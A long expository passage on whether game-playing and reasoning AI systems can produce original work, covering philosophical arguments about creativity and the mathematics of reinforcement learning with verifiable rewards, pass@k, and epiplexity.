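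AlphaZero produces its moves by a repeatable process, so whether it passes the test depends on what counts as an explanation. Its designers can say that the network proposed a move, the search tried it many times and its average value stayed high. If that is enough, AlphaZero fails, as does almost any program whose steps an engineer can trace. But the same explanation would also fit a blunder. A stricter standard would require explaining why the network valued one position over another. To do that, someone would have to interpret millions of learned parameters, and Schut and colleagues needed a substantial research project to recover a handful of chess concepts from them. By that standard, AlphaZero passes for many of its moves.

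Either way, the program would stop passing the test if researchers found a way to explain all of its network's judgements, even though it would play exactly the same moves. How hard an output is to explain depends on what the observers know, so, like surprise, it gives little indication of where the output came from.

### The argument from specification

The objection is more persuasive without any appeal to surprise. Mind Matters' *Why AI Appears To Create Things* (2019), an opinion piece, holds that the creative initiative behind AlphaGo "resides entirely in the DeepMind team", who had the insight to let the program play against itself. The piece also claims that AlphaGo chose its moves only because its earlier training data suggested them. That is misleading about Move 37, which the search chose against the network's prediction. But the claim about initiative doesn't depend on this detail,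 and it can be stated as an argument:

1. The rules and the objective of a task determine which outputs are good.
2. The system only finds outputs that are good by this standard.
3. Whoever sets the standard originates the outputs that meet it.
4. Therefore the people who set the standard originated the system's outputs, and the system did not.

In board games, the rules and objective do determine what is good. Go has no dice or hidden information, so its rules fix the best result that each player can force from any position. Nobody can calculate these results for the full game, but they don't depend on anyone's taste. This is less clear for other tasks. Asking a program for a good poem, for example, doesn't determine which poems are good.

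The claim that the system finds outputs that meet the standard is only roughly true. AlphaZero and Stockfish had the same rules and the same aim but differed in when they gave up pawns, and KataGo lost encircled groups although it was also trained to win. The standard therefore does not determine which good moves a program will find, or whether it will find them at all.

A critic can respond by counting the learning program as part of what the makers specified. The exact code, the random numbers it draws and the timing of the hardware together determine everything the program does, including its best moves. This may well be true, but they also determine its blunders, and the makers knew no more about the best moves than about the blunders. The same argument would put human originality in doubt, because people's ideas have earlier causes too. Turing asked who could be certain that his own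 original work hadn't simply grown from a seed his teachers planted.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that whoever sets a standard originates whatever meets it. DeepMind didn't write the rules of Go, so if setting the standard were enough, the credit for Move 37 would go to the unknown people who devised the game thousands of years ago, as would the credit for every move Lee Sedol ever played. In 1714 the British Parliament offered a prize for a method of finding longitude at sea and specified the accuracy required. People credit the sea clock that met this standard to John Harrison, the clockmaker who built it.

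Bozenhard gives the example of the Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in 1956. It proved most of the theorems in one chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and for one theorem it found a more elegant proof than theirs. Whitehead and Russell had laid down the axioms and the rules of inference, but it would be strange to say that they originated a proof better than the one they published.

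The critic would naturally answer that Harrison was a person and the Logic Theorist is not. That may be a good reason to deny the program credit, but it doesn't affect who set the standard. It also doesn't mean that the program's makers should get the credit instead. Franceschelli and Musolesi observe that nature produces new, valuable and surprising shells and leaves without a creative agent. If a machine can't originate anything, AlphaZero's sacrifices may have no originator either. DeepMind's team would still deserve great credit for building AlphaZero, but that is a different achievement from finding the moves.

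### Three senses of "already there"

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the thought that the good moves were in some sense already there when the makers finished their work. This could mean that the moves followed logically from what the makers specified, that the makers foresaw them, or that the makers intended them. A move can be "already there" in one of these senses but not in the others.

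| Result | Did the rules settle whether it was good? | Did the makers foresee it? | Did the makers intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opening move that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played from a prepared list | Yes, though nobody can calculate the answer | Yes | Yes, as that particular move |
| The Logic Theorist's more elegant proof | They settled that it was valid; elegance is a further judgement | No | Only as a proof of the theorem |
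| AlphaGo's Move 37 | Yes, though nobody can calculate the answer | No | Only as a move that would help to win |
| KataGo's failure to protect encircled groups | Yes, it was an error | No | No |

Lovelace's phrase about what people are "already acquainted with" fits results that the makers foresaw. It describes a prepared opening well and Move 37 badly. A critic who wants to apply it to Move 37 has to fall back on logical consequence, and that proves too much. Every theorem of arithmetic that a mathematician proves from the axioms also follows from them, so no mathematician would ever have originated a proof. (Whether working out consequences can create information, in a mathematical sense of the word, is a separate question.)

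Intention is harder to assess, because people can intend a kind of result without having a specific one in mind. DeepMind's team wanted AlphaGo to play strong moves, and Move 37 was one, but any other winning move would have satisfied them equally. An editor who commissions a good article intends every sentence of it in the same weak sense, which makes her partly responsible for the article but not its author.

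Even if the argument from specification succeeded, it would show only that AlphaZero's makers deserve the credit for its play, not that the play is recombined training data.

### Exploring a practice and changing it

Critics can also argue that the results are limited, whoever deserves credit for them. In Boden's terms, a system with fixed rules and a fixed objective can explore its conceptual space but can't transform it. The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly defends a version of this claim in *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019). His example of real creativity is Arnold Schoenberg, the composer who rejected conventional tonality. A concert Schoenberg conducted in Vienna in 1913 ended in a riot, but film composers and jazz musicians later absorbed his techniques. Kelly argues that Schoenberg changed what people understand music to be.

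Kelly accepts that AlphaGo and its successors have a strong claim to have created a new way of playing Go. But a Go strategy is good if and only if it wins, and nothing a player discovers can change that. He therefore calls Go a "toy domain". The deepest human creativity changes what people count as good, and he thinks this cannot happen in a game with an objective measure of success.

If a program settled a famous open problem in mathematics with a clever proof, Kelly would likewise compare it to AlphaGo. He thinks Emmy Noether and Alexander Grothendieck did something greater, because they introduced new forms of reasoning and convinced other mathematicians that these mattered. In his view, a machine could not match them by producing a proof too complicated for anyone to follow, because a proof has to convince a community of experts who can understand it.

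Kelly doesn't think fixed rules are the main obstacle. He says people could easily build a program that modifies its own rules of composition and writes music as strange as Schoenberg's once seemed. But he argues that listeners would still be wrong to hear in it a vision of what the world should be, because an algorithm is not a moral agent. This argument would also apply to a machine that chose its own goals. It also means that no piece of music, however new, could count as evidence against him.

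Kelly's contrast also leaves out a change in how Go is played. Winning is the final standard, but players also rely on working standards, such as which openings are sound and how far from the edge to play a shoulder hit. Programs overturned several of these, and Kelly himself acknowledges that they vindicated opening moves long thought to be ill-conceived. Much valuable human work also changes working standards without changing the final one. For example, a doctor who finds a better treatment for malaria changes how other doctors treat it without changing what counts as a cure.

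Franceschelli and Musolesi reach a conclusion close to Kelly's. They think language-model agents can't yet achieve transformational creativity, because the agents only interpolate and extrapolate, and because they lack creative abduction, the kind of inference in which a thinker invents a new law to make sense of the evidence. Current models, they argue, can derive a new theorem from established premises but can't form original premises from experience. They would take a new programming paradigm or a novel non-Euclidean geometry as a sign of transformational creativity.

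Their main reason, that agents sample from a model of human language, doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which contains no such model. AlphaZero is limited by the rules of the game. Geometers arrived at non-Euclidean geometry by giving up Euclid's parallel postulate, but AlphaZero can't give up a rule of chess. A grandmaster can't do so during a game either. A diagonal rook move would be illegal, and nobody would say that it had transformed chess.

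The more telling difference is that the grandmaster can invent another game, whereas DeepMind gave AlphaZero no way to act on anything except the current position. This limits what AlphaZero can create, but it isn't evidence against the originality of what it finds within chess. Researchers are trying to remove the limit by building systems that set their own tasks.

Franceschelli and Musolesi also distinguish doing something creative from being creative. To be creative, they say, a system must have intrinsic motivation, keep learning from experience, and have its own intentions and personality. In their view, an agent built on a language model meets none of these requirements, partly because what happens in one episode does not change the model. Self-play training meets only the requirement for continued learning, since every batch of games changes the network, but AlphaZero still has no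 intrinsic interest in chess.

In *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, the engineer Yong Zeng turns such worries into ten requirements for a creative machine. He concentrates on what a system does in its surroundings and leaves aside whether it is conscious. The machine must represent its environment, attend to a limited part of it, notice what is wrong or missing there, intervene, observe the consequences and update what it knows. It must also be able to "rescope", or revise what it treats as relevant and what it counts as a problem. Zeng regards rescoping as the main difference between creativity and routine optimization. The remaining requirements are that small steps build up into larger structures, that values shape the process throughout, and that the machine coexist well with people.

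Zeng warns against using the list as a pass-or-fail test, and AlphaZero's results on it are mixed. It acts, observes the result and learns from it millions of times, and a long plan can emerge from its individual moves. It can also come to give less weight to the number of pawns and more to the freedom of its pieces, which is a modest kind of rescoping. But people decided that winning at chess was the problem, and AlphaZero can't change that. The requirements about values and living with people seem out of place in an account of creativity, since a forger who invents a new way to age paper is creative however badly he treats his customers.

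### Crediting the program

Other philosophers are more willing to call AlphaGo creative. In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, Marta Halina, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, assesses the program by the standards of comparative psychology, which studies how different species think and behave. Researchers in this field can't ask a crow what it meant to do, so they have developed ways to judge its problem-solving from its behaviour.

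In *Creativity and AI*, a talk on the same work, Halina (2020) explains that AlphaGo lacks the domain generality of creative problem-solving in animals. It can use what it knows only in Go, whereas a crow can apply its knowledge in many situations. But in the paper she finds another creative capacity in AlphaGo, mental scenario building, because it uses tree search to work through possible futures before it acts.

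When a crow bends a piece of wire to lift food out of a tube, the crow deserves credit for the solution, even though an experimenter chose the goal and set up the apparatus. A critic might say that AlphaGo is different because, unlike the crow, it was built by engineers. Engineers did build it, but building something that can solve problems is different from solving them.

Bozenhard gives AlphaGo more credit than Halina does. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, he argues that creativity belongs to those who can take part in a practice, and that people should judge this ability by performance, not by looking for hidden mental states. To take part, a system must contribute things that make sense within the practice, and do so reliably, somewhat independently, and flexibly enough to respond to new situations. AlphaGo does all this in Go. The language and image generators he discusses,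 from around the time ChatGPT appeared, showed only "glimpses" of creativity in his view.

Bozenhard also distinguishes creative work within a practice from work that changes the practice and from work that invents a new one. He credits AlphaGo with changing Go, because human players adopted its strategies. Lee Sedol also came to regard the program as creative. Kelly would agree with Bozenhard about almost all of these facts. They differ because Kelly is thinking of the aim of Go, which stayed the same, while Bozenhard is thinking of how people pursue it.

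Bozenhard thought that inventing a new practice was still very difficult for AI, because an inventor needs to know which questions matter to people. He also noted that the practices in which AI takes part most fully tend to have strict rules and a clear measure of success, which lets programmers state precisely what the system should be rewarded for. Although an objective doesn't supply a system's discoveries, the critics are right that it determines which ones the system can recognise as valuable. AlphaGo, for example, had no way to value a beautiful move that lost, because its objective was to win.

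## The case that the seed model sets the limit

Unlike AlphaZero, a reasoning model starts from a seed model trained on human text. Many researchers suspect that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model against a verifier, mostly teaches it to pick out good answers that the seed model could already produce. If so, a reasoning model can become much more reliable than its seed model without going beyond what the seed model learned from human text.

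### Why failure teaches nothing

Suppose a model attempts a hard algebra problem eight times, and each attempt is rewarded only if its answer is correct. Group relative policy optimization, a common training method, gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards give the model nothing to learn from. This supports the case that the seed model sets the limit, because the model must sometimes solve a problem before this method can make it better at solving it.

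A = (r − r̄) / s,

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Training reinforces attempts with a positive advantage and suppresses those with a negative one. If one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

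When a model attempts a hard problem several times, often every attempt fails. If it solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) gives this probability as 43 per cent when p is 10 per cent and 92 per cent when p is 1 per cent.

A whole training run may not give a model many more attempts at each problem. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) trained models on 48,000 maths problems for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, which averages about 34 attempts per problem over the run. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only about a 3 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 34.

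A language model can fail the same maths problem indefinitely, leaving it no correct attempt to learn from. Self-play in Go doesn't have this difficulty, because one side wins every game even when both play at random.

### The best policy under a penalty

Developers often penalize a model for moving away from the seed model, partly to stop it from losing other abilities. Write q(y | x) for the seed model's probability of giving answer y to problem x, and π(y | x) for the trained model's. Training then tries to increase

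E[R(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ q).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/q) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = q(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can use this definition of π* to rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes when π equals π*.

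Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.1. The formula leaves the weight of wrong answers unchanged and multiplies the weight of a correct one by e¹⁰, or about 22,026. If the seed model gives the only correct answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, that answer's weight becomes 22.03, against 0.999 for all the wrong answers together. Its new probability is 22.03 / (22.03 + 0.999), or about 96 per cent. If it starts at 1 in a billion, the same multiplication raises its probability to only about 2 in 100,000.

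| Seed probability of the correct answer | Best policy, β = 0.1 | Best policy, β = 0.05 | Average attempts before the seed model finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | Over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.2% | 99.8% | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.002% | 33% | 1 billion |

The formula makes the result depend on the seed model, but it rules out only answers whose seed probability is exactly zero. Halving the penalty raises the probability of the one-in-a-billion answer to 33 per cent. Zhou therefore argues that the practical limit comes from sampling. Developers can't compute the best policy directly, so they approximate it by rewarding answers the model produces, and an answer it produces once in a billion attempts won't get a reward.

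### Pass@k

To compare what two models can reach, researchers give each of them many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.001 on each attempt, its pass@1 is 0.1 per cent and its pass@1000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Some runs of 1,000 attempts contain several successes and others contain none, which is why pass@1000 is below 100 per cent.

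On a single problem, the model with the higher p is ahead at every k, but across a set of problems the order can change as k grows. Suppose a seed model solves problem A half the time and problem B once in a hundred attempts, while the trained model always solves A and never solves B. The trained model's average pass@1 is 50 per cent, and the seed model's is 25.5 per cent. With 500 attempts, the seed model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model stays at 50 per cent. Yang Yue and colleagues reported this kind of reversal in real models in 2025, and their result did much to start the current debate.

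The reweighting formula doesn't predict such a loss. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash?* that if training reached the best policy for each problem separately, pass@k could not fall for any k, because every correct answer would become more likely. If a model loses the ability to solve problem B, training must have missed the best policy for B, either because it sampled too few correct answers or because training on other problems changed the model's behaviour on B.

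### The support argument

A model's support is the set of outputs it gives a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues use this idea to state the strictest case for a limit. If the seed model gives a correct answer zero probability, training never samples that answer and so never rewards it. The trained model's support therefore lies within the seed model's. As k grows, the trained model's pass@k can't end up above the seed model's, since extra attempts don't help with an answer that has no chance of appearing.

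The argument assumes that training is "on-policy", meaning that the model learns only from its own current samples, with no worked solutions from people or stronger models. It also assumes that the probability of an unsampled answer stays at zero while training changes the rest of the model.

The main weakness of the support argument is its assumption that the seed model gives some strings a probability of exactly zero. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero. Some sampling settings create zeros by discarding the least likely tokens, but the user can switch them off. The model's support is then every possible string, as it would be for a program that typed tokens at random, and includes a correct proof of any theorem whose proof is short enough to fit. The support argument still holds in this case, but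 it doesn't rule out any output.

A correct answer is useful in practice only if it turns up within a realistic number of attempts. Wu and colleagues therefore count only correct answers whose probability is above a small threshold ε, rather than zero. They call the result "empirical support". Effective support is the same idea with the number of samples stated. If 8,192 independent attempts at a problem all fail, one can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of success on each attempt is below about 1 in 2,700. The problem is then outside the model's effective support at 8,192 samples, although it might be inside at a million.

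The threshold makes most sense when applied to the chance of producing some correct solution, which Wu and colleagues' experiments reflect by counting solved problems. Almost any particular long solution would fall below the threshold, since a solution of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability below 1 in 10⁴⁵.

Effective support can expand. In the worked example, the probability of an answer rose from 1 in 1,000 to 96 per cent, which moved it from well outside the effective support at ten samples to inside it. Whether to call that a new ability or a more reliable old one is partly a question of wording, but the improvement matters to someone who can make only ten attempts.

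An answer can be within the seed model's effective support without having come from its training data. For example, a model that proves an open conjecture once in a thousand attempts has produced a proof that nobody had written. So even if the seed model sets the limit on reinforcement learning, the recombination charge doesn't follow. A critic must still show that the seed model itself only recombines its training data.

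### How training can reach answers it never sampled

Training a network on one problem also affects how it handles others, because it uses the same parameters for every problem. This weakens the case for a limit, which would be strongest if there were no such effect. Cheng and colleagues model the effect by assuming that a language model first selects a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. If training multiplies a strategy's probability on one problem by some factor, its weight on another problem is multiplied by that factor raised to the power c, where c measures how similar the network's representations of the two problems are.

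Suppose a model has two strategies for a practice problem, and training raises its chance of choosing the better one from 10 to 90 per cent. The odds of that choice rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. On a new problem with c = 0.5, the odds of choosing the same strategy grow by √81, or 9. If the chance of choosing it there started at 1 in 1,000, training on three unrelated practice problems of this kind would multiply the odds by 729 and raise the chance to about 42 per cent, without the model having attempted the new problem.

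The same mechanism does harm when the practice problems favour a strategy that fails on the new problem, because training then suppresses the strategies that would have worked. *The Invisible Leash?* proves that pass@k can't fall, but its proof doesn't cover this case because it treats each problem separately. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) considers strategies shared across problems and proves that, once these strategies have specialized, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on some problem. If the loss falls on the hardest problems, the seed model overtakes the trained one at large k. Transfer can therefore expand or reduce the set of problems a model can solve, and in both of these theories the strategies come from the seed model.

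Transfer also explains how easier problems could lead to harder ones. A model that gets each column of a long addition right half the time will get all ten columns of a ten-digit sum right about once in a thousand attempts, so training on such sums would rarely produce a success. It will get both columns of a two-digit sum right a quarter of the time, so training on those would produce many. If practice on short sums raises its accuracy to 95 per cent per column, and the skill transfers to longer sums, it will solve about 60 per cent of the ten-digit ones. But the skill may not transfer, because a network can learn to add in the first two columns without learning to do so in the seventh.

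### Partial credit

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) probably give the strongest formal version of the seed-model limit in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. They study a simplified language model in which only the final layer learns and each problem has one correct answer of N tokens from a vocabulary of size V. If the seed model gives that answer with probability α, training can make it reliable with a number of reward checks that grows roughly as 1/α. If the seed model does no better than chance, α is 1/V^N and the number of checks grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

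They also prove a lower bound showing that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid this cost when rewards depend only on the final answer. Their model shares its parameters across problems, so the bound covers learners that try to exploit transfer. But the worst case is a problem set constructed to be hard, and real problems may be easier.

The model needs far fewer attempts if it gets a reward for each correct step, known as a process reward. A combination lock with 20 dials of ten digits each has 10²⁰ possible combinations if it opens only when every dial is right, but 200 tries are enough if each dial clicks at the right digit. Process rewards similarly reduce the worst-case number of checks from roughly V^N to roughly N × V, where V is the vocabulary size and N is the number of tokens in the answer. The seed model then needs only a reasonable chance of producing the next correct token,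 rather than having to produce the whole answer by luck.

Process rewards answer the objection that a model can't learn where it never fully succeeds, but they require the checker to provide a lot of information. In the theory, the checker confirms after every token that the answer so far matches the correct one, which amounts to revealing an answer key one token at a time. Real checkers provide less information. A proof checker, for example, can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads towards the theorem. When a model gets past its seed model with the help of process rewards, part of its progress therefore comes from the checker's information.

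### When a model can learn to combine its skills

A final reward can sometimes provide partial credit without any checking of the steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a model that already has a set of basic skills and must learn which one to use at each step. A verifier sees only the final result. They define the task-advantage ratio of a skill at a given step as

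ρ = P(success | the model uses the skill) / P(success | it doesn't).

On average, training reinforces a skill when ρ is above 1 and suppresses it when ρ is below 1. If the right skill has a clear advantage at every step, and keeps it as the model improves, the number of training rounds needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose a solution has ten steps, the seed model chooses the right skill 30 per cent of the time at each, and each wrong choice halves the chance of passing. A fully correct chain appears in only about 6 of every million attempts, but about 1.3 per cent of attempts pass because the model can recover from some mistakes. At every step, attempts that use the right skill are twice as likely to pass as those that don't, so training can build up the correct chain from flawed attempts long before the model has sampled the whole chain.

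Parity problems lack this structure. The model must work out whether the number of −1s in certain hidden positions of a string is odd or even. Choosing one of these positions correctly helps only if all the other choices are right too, and any wrong set of positions still gives the right answer half the time. For a string of length d, a seed model that chooses at random gets an advantage of only 1 in 2^(d−1) from a correct choice, so training time can grow exponentially with d. Barzilai and colleagues doubt that ordinary reasoning problems are like this, since a wrong step usually makes a wrong answer more likely.

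The skills in this theory are fixed, so training can only arrange them in new sequences. The theory leaves open whether training can also create skills the seed model lacked.

A poor seed model can hold training back even when it already produces perfect answers. In an example from Barzilai and colleagues, the problem is a single digit, which is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the model must write two more digits. The verifier accepts 1, 1 for either problem but accepts 2, 2 only when the problem is 1. A model that always wrote 1, 1 would therefore get a perfect score, while one that always wrote 2, 2 would get half.

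Suppose the seed model writes a 1 with probability 0.2 at each step. An attempt that begins with 1 succeeds 20 per cent of the time, when another 1 follows. An attempt that begins with 2 succeeds 40 per cent of the time, because another 2 follows in 80 per cent of cases and the verifier accepts that pair for half the problems. Training therefore favours 2s and settles at a score of 50 per cent, although the seed model wrote the perfect answer in 4 per cent of its attempts. Training reaches a perfect score only if the seed model's initial probability of writing a 1 is above one third. This limit depends on the model using the same probabilities for both problems. If the probabilities could differ, training on the problem 2 would reinforce only 1s, since no other answer to it passes.

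## Whether computing from fixed rules can yield new information

A critic who believes that the rules of chess already contained AlphaZero's moves can appeal to mathematics as well as philosophy. Two standard measures of information seem to imply that a calculation can't produce more information than went into it. By both measures, AlphaZero learned almost nothing from its 44 million games. If that is right, a system that generates its own data only rearranges what its makers supplied, even when they supplied rules and no examples.

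### Measures that ignore computing time

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured information by the uncertainty it removes. A result with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits. Heads on a fair coin carries one bit, and a result that was certain in advance carries none. The average over all possible results is the entropy,

H(X) = E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Applying a fixed rule f to data X can't increase its entropy H, so H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). Ten fair coin flips contain ten bits of entropy, and a fixed calculation on their results yields at most ten.

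The data processing inequality is a related result about what one thing reveals about another. Let W be a patient's bone, X an X-ray of it, and Y a sharpened picture that software makes from the X-ray alone. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I counts the bits that the picture reveals about the bone. Sharpening may make a fracture easier to see, but it can't reveal one that left no trace on the X-ray. By the same reasoning, text that a language model writes after training on human text can reveal no more about the world than the human text did.

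AlphaZero scores poorly by this standard. The rules of chess are fixed, so the only uncertain inputs are the random numbers used in training, which a computer usually generates from one short starting number. If that number has 64 bits and the hardware adds no randomness, the finished network has at most 64 bits of entropy, none of which is information about chess.

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a measure that doesn't depend on probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. The first million digits of π look patternless, but a short program prints them, so their complexity is low. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Computation can't add much here either, because

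K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant. AlphaZero's weights take megabytes to store. But a program containing the rules of chess, the training procedure and the starting number would reproduce every one of them, and that program is short.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this conclusion clearly misses something. It would also mean that mathematicians learn nothing new when they reason from axioms. They trace the problem to both measures' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Kolmogorov complexity counts the length of the training program but not the thousands of processor-hours it needs to run. Someone who wants to win a game of chess this evening can use the trained network right away, but would have to run the training program first.

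### Information for a limited observer

Cryptography already relies on this distinction. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret key into a long string that no efficient program can tell apart from coin flips without the key. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but cryptographers widely assume they do. The string has no more Shannon entropy than the key. Yet Finzi and colleagues prove that nearly every bit of it counts as random for any observer limited to efficient programs, so a fixed calculation can create randomness for such an observer.

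Randomness isn't knowledge, however, so they separate what such an observer can learn from what remains unpredictable. Take all the programs that can run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the data X. The best of them gives the shortest total description:

P* = the program that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the number of bits needed to record whatever the program fails to predict. The length of the best program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure this observer can learn from them. The other term for that program, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy.

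Suppose the data are a million bits long. A 100-bit program that treats each bit as a coin flip leaves a million bits to record. A 5,000-bit program that predicts every bit with 90 per cent confidence, and is right nine times in ten, leaves about 469,000. If no other program within the time limit does better, the epiplexity is 5,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 469,000 bits. An observer with a thousand times as much computing time might be able to run a 600-bit program that reproduces the data exactly. For that observer, the data would have an epiplexity of 600 bits and a time-bounded entropy of zero.

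Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from the loss curve. The loss is the number of bits the network needs to record the next example, and it falls as the network learns. The estimate is

|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)],

where P_i is the network just before it trains on example Z_i, and P_M is the finished network. This is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If five examples cost 8, 6, 5, 4 and 4 bits during training, and the finished network needs 4 bits for each, the estimate is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 bits. Noise gives a flat curve and a simple pattern gives a curve that drops at once, so both leave little area. A long, slow decline leaves a lot.

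Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this loss-curve estimate isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the difference needn't be a bound. They also use a stricter method that takes two to ten times as long, training a second network on samples from the first and counting the bits needed to guide it. The loss-curve estimates are typically several times larger than the strict ones, but the two methods usually rank datasets similarly, so the rankings are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

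### The cellular-automaton experiment

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step each cell takes a new value that depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

Finzi and colleagues filled a row of 64 cells at random, applied one rule 48 times, and trained language-model networks to predict the final row from the first. They did this for three rules, using 100 million tokens of data for each.

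| Rule | When a cell becomes 1 | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | When its left neighbour was 0 | Fell quickly, then levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | When exactly one of these was true: its left neighbour was 1; the cell or its right neighbour was 1 | Made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | When exactly one of these was true: the cell was 1; at least one neighbour was 1 | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

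Rule 15 flips each value and moves it one cell to the right. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, leaving the original pattern 48 cells to the right. A network learns this shift almost immediately. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing useful. Rule 54 mixes disorder with recognisable patterns that travel along the row and collide.

The formulas for rules 30 and 54 differ only in that the cell and its left neighbour swap places. The programs that generated their data were equally short and used the same amount of computing, yet only rule 54 gave the networks much to learn. The length of a set of rules is therefore a poor guide to how much a limited learner can get from what the rules produce. The experiment is also the main evidence for the claim about structure, because the paper's proofs show that computation can create a lot of randomness but guarantee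 only a very modest amount of epiplexity.

Another experiment with rule 54 supports the critic in one respect. Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that could work through the rows in between. At first the direct networks did better, and their estimated epiplexity rose as they received more computing power. Past a certain point the step-by-step networks overtook them and the estimate dropped abruptly, probably because these networks had learned to apply the rule itself. The travelling patterns are worth learning only for an observer without enough computing power to run the rule.

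Similarly, no chess player can follow every possible game to its end. A player who could would have no use for ideas such as king safety, and for that player the critic would be right that the rules contain everything. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the theory to markets, warns that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner has the simulator's code. AlphaZero has the rules of chess, but its games still have value as data because it lacks the time to work out everything the rules imply.

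The definition is awkward for AlphaZero's defenders. An observer with enough computing power to repeat AlphaZero's training could replace the weights with the short training program, so the epiplexity of its games would be small for that observer. What AlphaZero learned is therefore new structure only relative to people and machines without that much computing power, though they include nearly every chess player.

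Finzi and colleagues also trained networks on the same human chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the final position first. The second format is harder to predict because the network has to work out how the position could have arisen, and it gave higher epiplexity. After further training, networks that had learned from it did about as well on chess puzzles as the others and were much better at judging which side had the advantage. Rearranging human data thus increased what a network learned from it, so showing that a system "only rearranged" its data does not show that it added nothing.

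In another experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The networks saw the sequence and part of the table, and learned to infer the missing part, which the program never had to do. Similarly, a novelist who chooses the murderer before writing doesn't have to solve the crime, but a model that predicts the name on the last page may have to. So the data processing inequality doesn't prevent a network from learning a skill that its data source never used. Whether a particular language model has learned such a skill is a separate empirical question.

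### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers have faced the same puzzle in logic. An argument is valid only if its premises already contain its conclusion, but then we seem to learn nothing new from it. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called the lack of a good answer to this puzzle the "scandal of deduction".

The puzzle is clearest under a measure that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed in the early 1950s, in which a statement's information depends on the possibilities it rules out. The clues in a properly made sudoku rule out every completed grid except one, so by this measure the solution adds no information. But someone who has read the clues still has to work out which numbers go in the empty squares.

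Hintikka distinguished depth information, which deduction can't increase, from surface information, which it can. He thought deduction is informative when it brings new individuals into an argument, much as a geometer draws an extra line to prove a theorem about a triangle. Critics later objected that his measure covers only some deductions.

Floridi and D'Agostino (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, start from the difficulty of finding out whether a conclusion follows from its premises. No procedure can determine this for every argument in first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"). Even for the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not", probably no method is always fast. If nobody can reliably find a conclusion in the premises, it is hard to see in what useful sense they contain it. Floridi and D'Agostino therefore grade deductions by how much "virtual information" they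 use, which is information the reasoner doesn't have but temporarily supposes.

Suppose a detective knows that either the butler or the cook is guilty, that the gardener lied if the butler did it, and that the gardener lied if the cook did it. To conclude that the gardener lied, she has to suppose that the butler is guilty and see what follows, then do the same for the cook. Two cases are easy to check, but twenty independent either-or questions give more than a million combinations. A chess player looking ahead makes much the same kind of supposition, imagining a move, then a reply, then an answer to that reply.

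Epiplexity and the proposal by Floridi and D'Agostino both drop the assumption that anyone who has the premises also has their consequences. Turing identified this assumption as the mistake made by Lovelace's followers.

### No free lunch and active information

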